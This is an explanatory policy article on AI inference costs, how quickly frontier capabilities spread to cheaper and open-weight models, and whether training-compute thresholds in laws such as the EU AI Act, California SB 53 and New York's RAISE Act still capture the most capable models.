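Denain agrees that the initial cost can be high but doubts that it lasts, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year.

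Denain gives the example of an AI that can first do a certain job for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold each year, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years. He warns that the decline may slow, since very small models may never have strong general abilities. He also warns that benchmarks may make distilled models look better than they are.

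These positions are partly compatible. Someone who needs a fixed level of performance can wait for the price to fall, while someone who always wants the best model keeps paying for the newest and most expensive results. Ord accepts that costs fall after a capability first appears. By Denain's range, a task that initially costs ten times too much to be worthwhile would become worthwhile in 12 to 17 months. Ord's broader concern, explained in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), is that steady gains from scaling require exponential growth in compute, which can't continue forever.

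Ord also tried to measure whether AI was becoming less competitive with human labour. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Dividing the cost by the task length gives an hourly rate. On the longest tasks it could manage, which take a human about an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. However, METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's, and Ord thinks the true costs may be several times lower.

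Costs can also rise because models do larger tasks. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes measuring the cost of AI as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $6. If a newer model does an eight-hour task for $48, the bill is eight times as high, but both models cost 5 percent as much as the engineer. If the newer model instead costs $48 for the original one-hour task, that is 40 percent of the engineer's charge, and Greenblatt would call only this second case inference scaling.

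He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence that this happened. Ord's figures for GPT-5 show that a single model can become less cost-effective as it nears its limit. It cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The longer tasks cost about 25 times as much in total but take a human less than three times as long. A mistaken token price would change both costs by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect this comparison.

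Record scores on GPQA Diamond have become more expensive even though its questions stay the same every year, so larger tasks can't explain the increase. It is still unclear whether the same is true for the longer jobs that METR measures, because Ord's estimates rely on uncertain prices for a handful of models.

### Computing capacity

Whether developers can keep increasing inference compute also depends on how many chips they have and how well those chips run models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6 times in a year. Computing capacity measured by arithmetic alone grew 2.6 times. Memory may account for some of the gap, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the total rate at which chips can read from memory was growing faster than arithmetic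 capacity.

The same analysis, from May 2026, estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it comes from indirect measures, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and doesn't account for the size of the models. If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which it thinks will quickly match today's best models.

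## Laws, policy analysis and cases: the spread of capabilities and compute thresholds

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that when a given level of AI performance gets cheaper, more people can afford it, but the largest developers also get better performance from the same budget. They call these the access effect and the performance effect.

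If training becomes ten times more efficient, a university with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $10 million, but a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the biggest spenders will tend to develop new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that many others will get them later. Governments can use the time in between to prepare defences.

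Their argument was about the cost of training. People can also get a capability by downloading a model or renting one, so the time available to prepare depends on how soon someone publishes a comparable model and how much that model costs to run.

### How fast capabilities spread

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1's price was $60, about 27 times as much. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models scored about the same on the 2024 AIME, with 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1.

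Running R1 independently was harder. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs about 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. But DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller open-weight models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the same contest, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6 percent. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

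Epoch AI found the same pattern more generally in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). The best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming GPU matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

For open-weight models of any size, the lag is now shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a composite index to when that open-weight model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release. R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time since OpenAI had announced o1. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights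 came out in November 2026. By 3 December, no better open-weight model was available and the gap had grown to 93 days.

These lags show no clear trend. They are based only on released models, so developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lags also vary by skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, about twice Raschka's overall figure. A government worried about cyberattacks may therefore have more time than it would expect from the general index.

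A matching score doesn't guarantee equal usefulness either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's revenue growth. Those newer models don't always come at R1's steep discount. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

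Both effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown described are visible so far. Many people get access to existing levels of performance within months, and the leading developers stay ahead by reaching new ones.

### What the threshold laws cover

Legislators wanted to place duties on the most capable models without burdening everyone else, and they chose training compute to separate the two.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Company test | What counts as training |
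|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Not defined |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the fullest duties | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
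| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The text passed in June 2025 also covered some distilled models |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

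The US order required developers to report on models above its thresholds. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

*California SB 53* (2025) has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. To address opposition to the bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

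New York's legislature first used compute spending to decide which companies its act would cover, with a threshold of $100 million spent on training frontier models. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. Unusually, the June 2025 text also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

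The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute, but this does little to bring distilled models over its threshold. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples was 10,000 tokens long, generating them with R1 would have taken about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is less than a five-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Even if DeepSeek discarded nine of every ten examples it generated, the fraction would be less than a five-hundredth.

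None of these rules counts the computation that customers use after release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws place obligations only on model developers. A customer therefore has no duties under either law, however much it spends on inference.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas a benchmark score requires a trained model. Outsiders can also check the compute figure against the chips the developer used. But they consider compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want a threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards the developer needs. They also expect regulators to update the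 threshold and add other measures over time.

Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to govern AI well. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger, older ones, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. Llama 3 8B was trained on more tokens, about 15 trillion to Falcon's 3.5 trillion, but because it is much smaller, it took only about a fifth as much compute by the usual formula. Hooker also objects that techniques applied after training, including longer reasoning, can improve a model without adding to the training compute that thresholds count.

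R1 is evidence for both of her points. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours of extra training, about 5 percent of what V3 had needed. Total training compute was therefore around 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twentieth of California's. R1 performed on par with o1 but would not have reached either threshold.

This means that a fixed threshold misses more as training methods improve. It doesn't refute Heim and Koessler, who never claimed that a filter catches everything. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in 27 months, so by early 2026 a developer could have used about 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ at the time of the US order.

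### Inference after release

Ord's objection concerns computation after training. He published it in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and revised it in October. He distinguishes inference by customers from inference that developers use to make training data, because the two have nearly opposite consequences.

His argument about customers starts from the fact that extra inference can partly replace training. The February version gives a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude:

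effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. That is above the general thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, although the model's actual training compute is well below both.

At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and one that takes 10,000 times as much compute costs $50. A customer with only a few important questions might be able to afford that, but nobody could afford it for ordinary use, since a billion such answers a day would cost $50 billion a day.

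The argument is weak where it assumes that a model can make good use of so much inference. Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, but he replies that developers are raising that limit, since o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. However, o3 is also better trained, so this doesn't show that o1-mini could have gained as much from the same amount of compute.

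In the benchmark runs that Ruiloba Portilla compared, however, extra tokens eventually stopped helping, and models with more training compute stayed ahead. So training compute still limits what inference can add, at least within a single run. The largest models can also benefit from extra inference. A training compute threshold can therefore still identify most of the strongest models, even if it no longer captures every model that can do a particular dangerous task.

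Ord later moved closer to this view. In February he expected inference scaling to derail governance based on compute thresholds. By October he wrote only that it could undermine the thresholds, and added that regulators need not abandon them.

### Open and stolen weights

Ord also argues that expensive inference makes a model's weights less important. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per answer, someone who steals or downloads it saves the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. At large scale, running the model would be most of the total cost. In October he added an exception for people who need only a few answers, for instance to help them obtain a chemical or biological weapon. For them the running cost is small, and inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for their purpose.

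Falling prices make the cost barrier temporary. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a task that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years.

But most of that decline came from new models that need less computation, which doesn't help someone who has only the old weights and benefits mainly from better chips and serving software. At 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, chips alone would take more than eleven years to cut the price a hundredfold. Ord's claim therefore holds up better for any particular stolen model than for the capability, which the thief will probably get sooner from a newer open-weight model.

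### Inference during training

A developer can also run a model at great expense, train a new model to produce its best answers directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Searching through possible moves helped it find stronger ones, and training then taught it to choose those without searching. The final version had a rating of 3,055 without search, which is about professional level, and 5,185 with search. In October 2025 Ord noted that nobody was known to have done this successfully with language models and that it might not work.

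If it does work, much of the argument about expensive inference reverses, because the improvement is in the weights and the model is both cheap to run and well worth stealing. The computation would count toward the EU's threshold, which includes synthetic data generation. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so it's open to dispute whether generating it counts as training.

Ord worries more about timing. The EU's duties apply when a company puts a model on the market, so a developer could improve its internal models for a long time without outsiders knowing. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring reports on internal use, but only for models above 10²⁶ operations.

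### What a threshold of 10²⁶ misses

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes post-training, so it is comparable with SB 53's definition. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

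If he is right, Anthropic falls under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework, because training a single model above the threshold is enough and its revenue is far above $500 million. But the law requires release reports and incident reports only for models above 10²⁶ operations, so most of the Claude models of 2026 would need neither. A rival that reached the same performance without crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law, however large its revenue.

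This may already have mattered in practice. *Anthropic says most Claude models this year trained below 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because of reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold.

The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ covers more of these models, but outsiders can't tell how many fall below it. Anthropic said that many used considerably less than 10²⁶ but gave no figures for individual models. The disclosure also casts doubt on Heim and Koessler's claim that others can verify training compute, because McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Regulators could make better estimates with access to a company's records, but they evidently can't rely on public estimates to enforce a threshold.

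### Proposed remedies

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Because algorithms are improving so quickly, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would do little more than restore the coverage that 10²⁶ offered in 2023, and regulators would have to keep lowering it. Each reduction would also cover more models. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025.

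Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, only for models trained to use long reasoning. This would have covered only a few models in early 2025, but reasoning models are now common, so it would apply to most new models. He rejects adding customers' inference compute to the total because whether a model was regulated would then depend on how someone used it.

Capability tests address the risk more directly than compute thresholds do. EU law already allows them as grounds for designation, but Ord notes that SB 53 doesn't. Testers must decide how much inference to allow. A small budget may miss what a determined user could get from the model, while a large one can cost thousands of dollars per task. Test results also go out of date, because a budget that only a large company can afford today may be within many people's reach in two years. Tests work best on a short list of models,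 which is a reason to keep a compute threshold for choosing them.

Other proposals regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing duties on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists 10²⁶ operations alongside a valuation above $10 billion, research spending or AI revenue above $500 million a year, and more than 500 AI staff. Ord sees merit in this approach because it can cover models that a company hasn't released. It would also have covered all of Anthropic's models in 2026, whatever compute they used.

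SB 53 is weak on small companies with efficient models. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced the law, was sceptical of general company-size tests and preferred compute combined with other measures. In November 2026 the Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training and after release.

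Even these standards would not apply to someone who downloads a model and pays for a few very long answers. For that case, Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend using the large developers' lead to find dangerous capabilities early and build defences against them. Epoch AI estimates that this lead currently gives defenders in cybersecurity six to seven months from a closed model's release.
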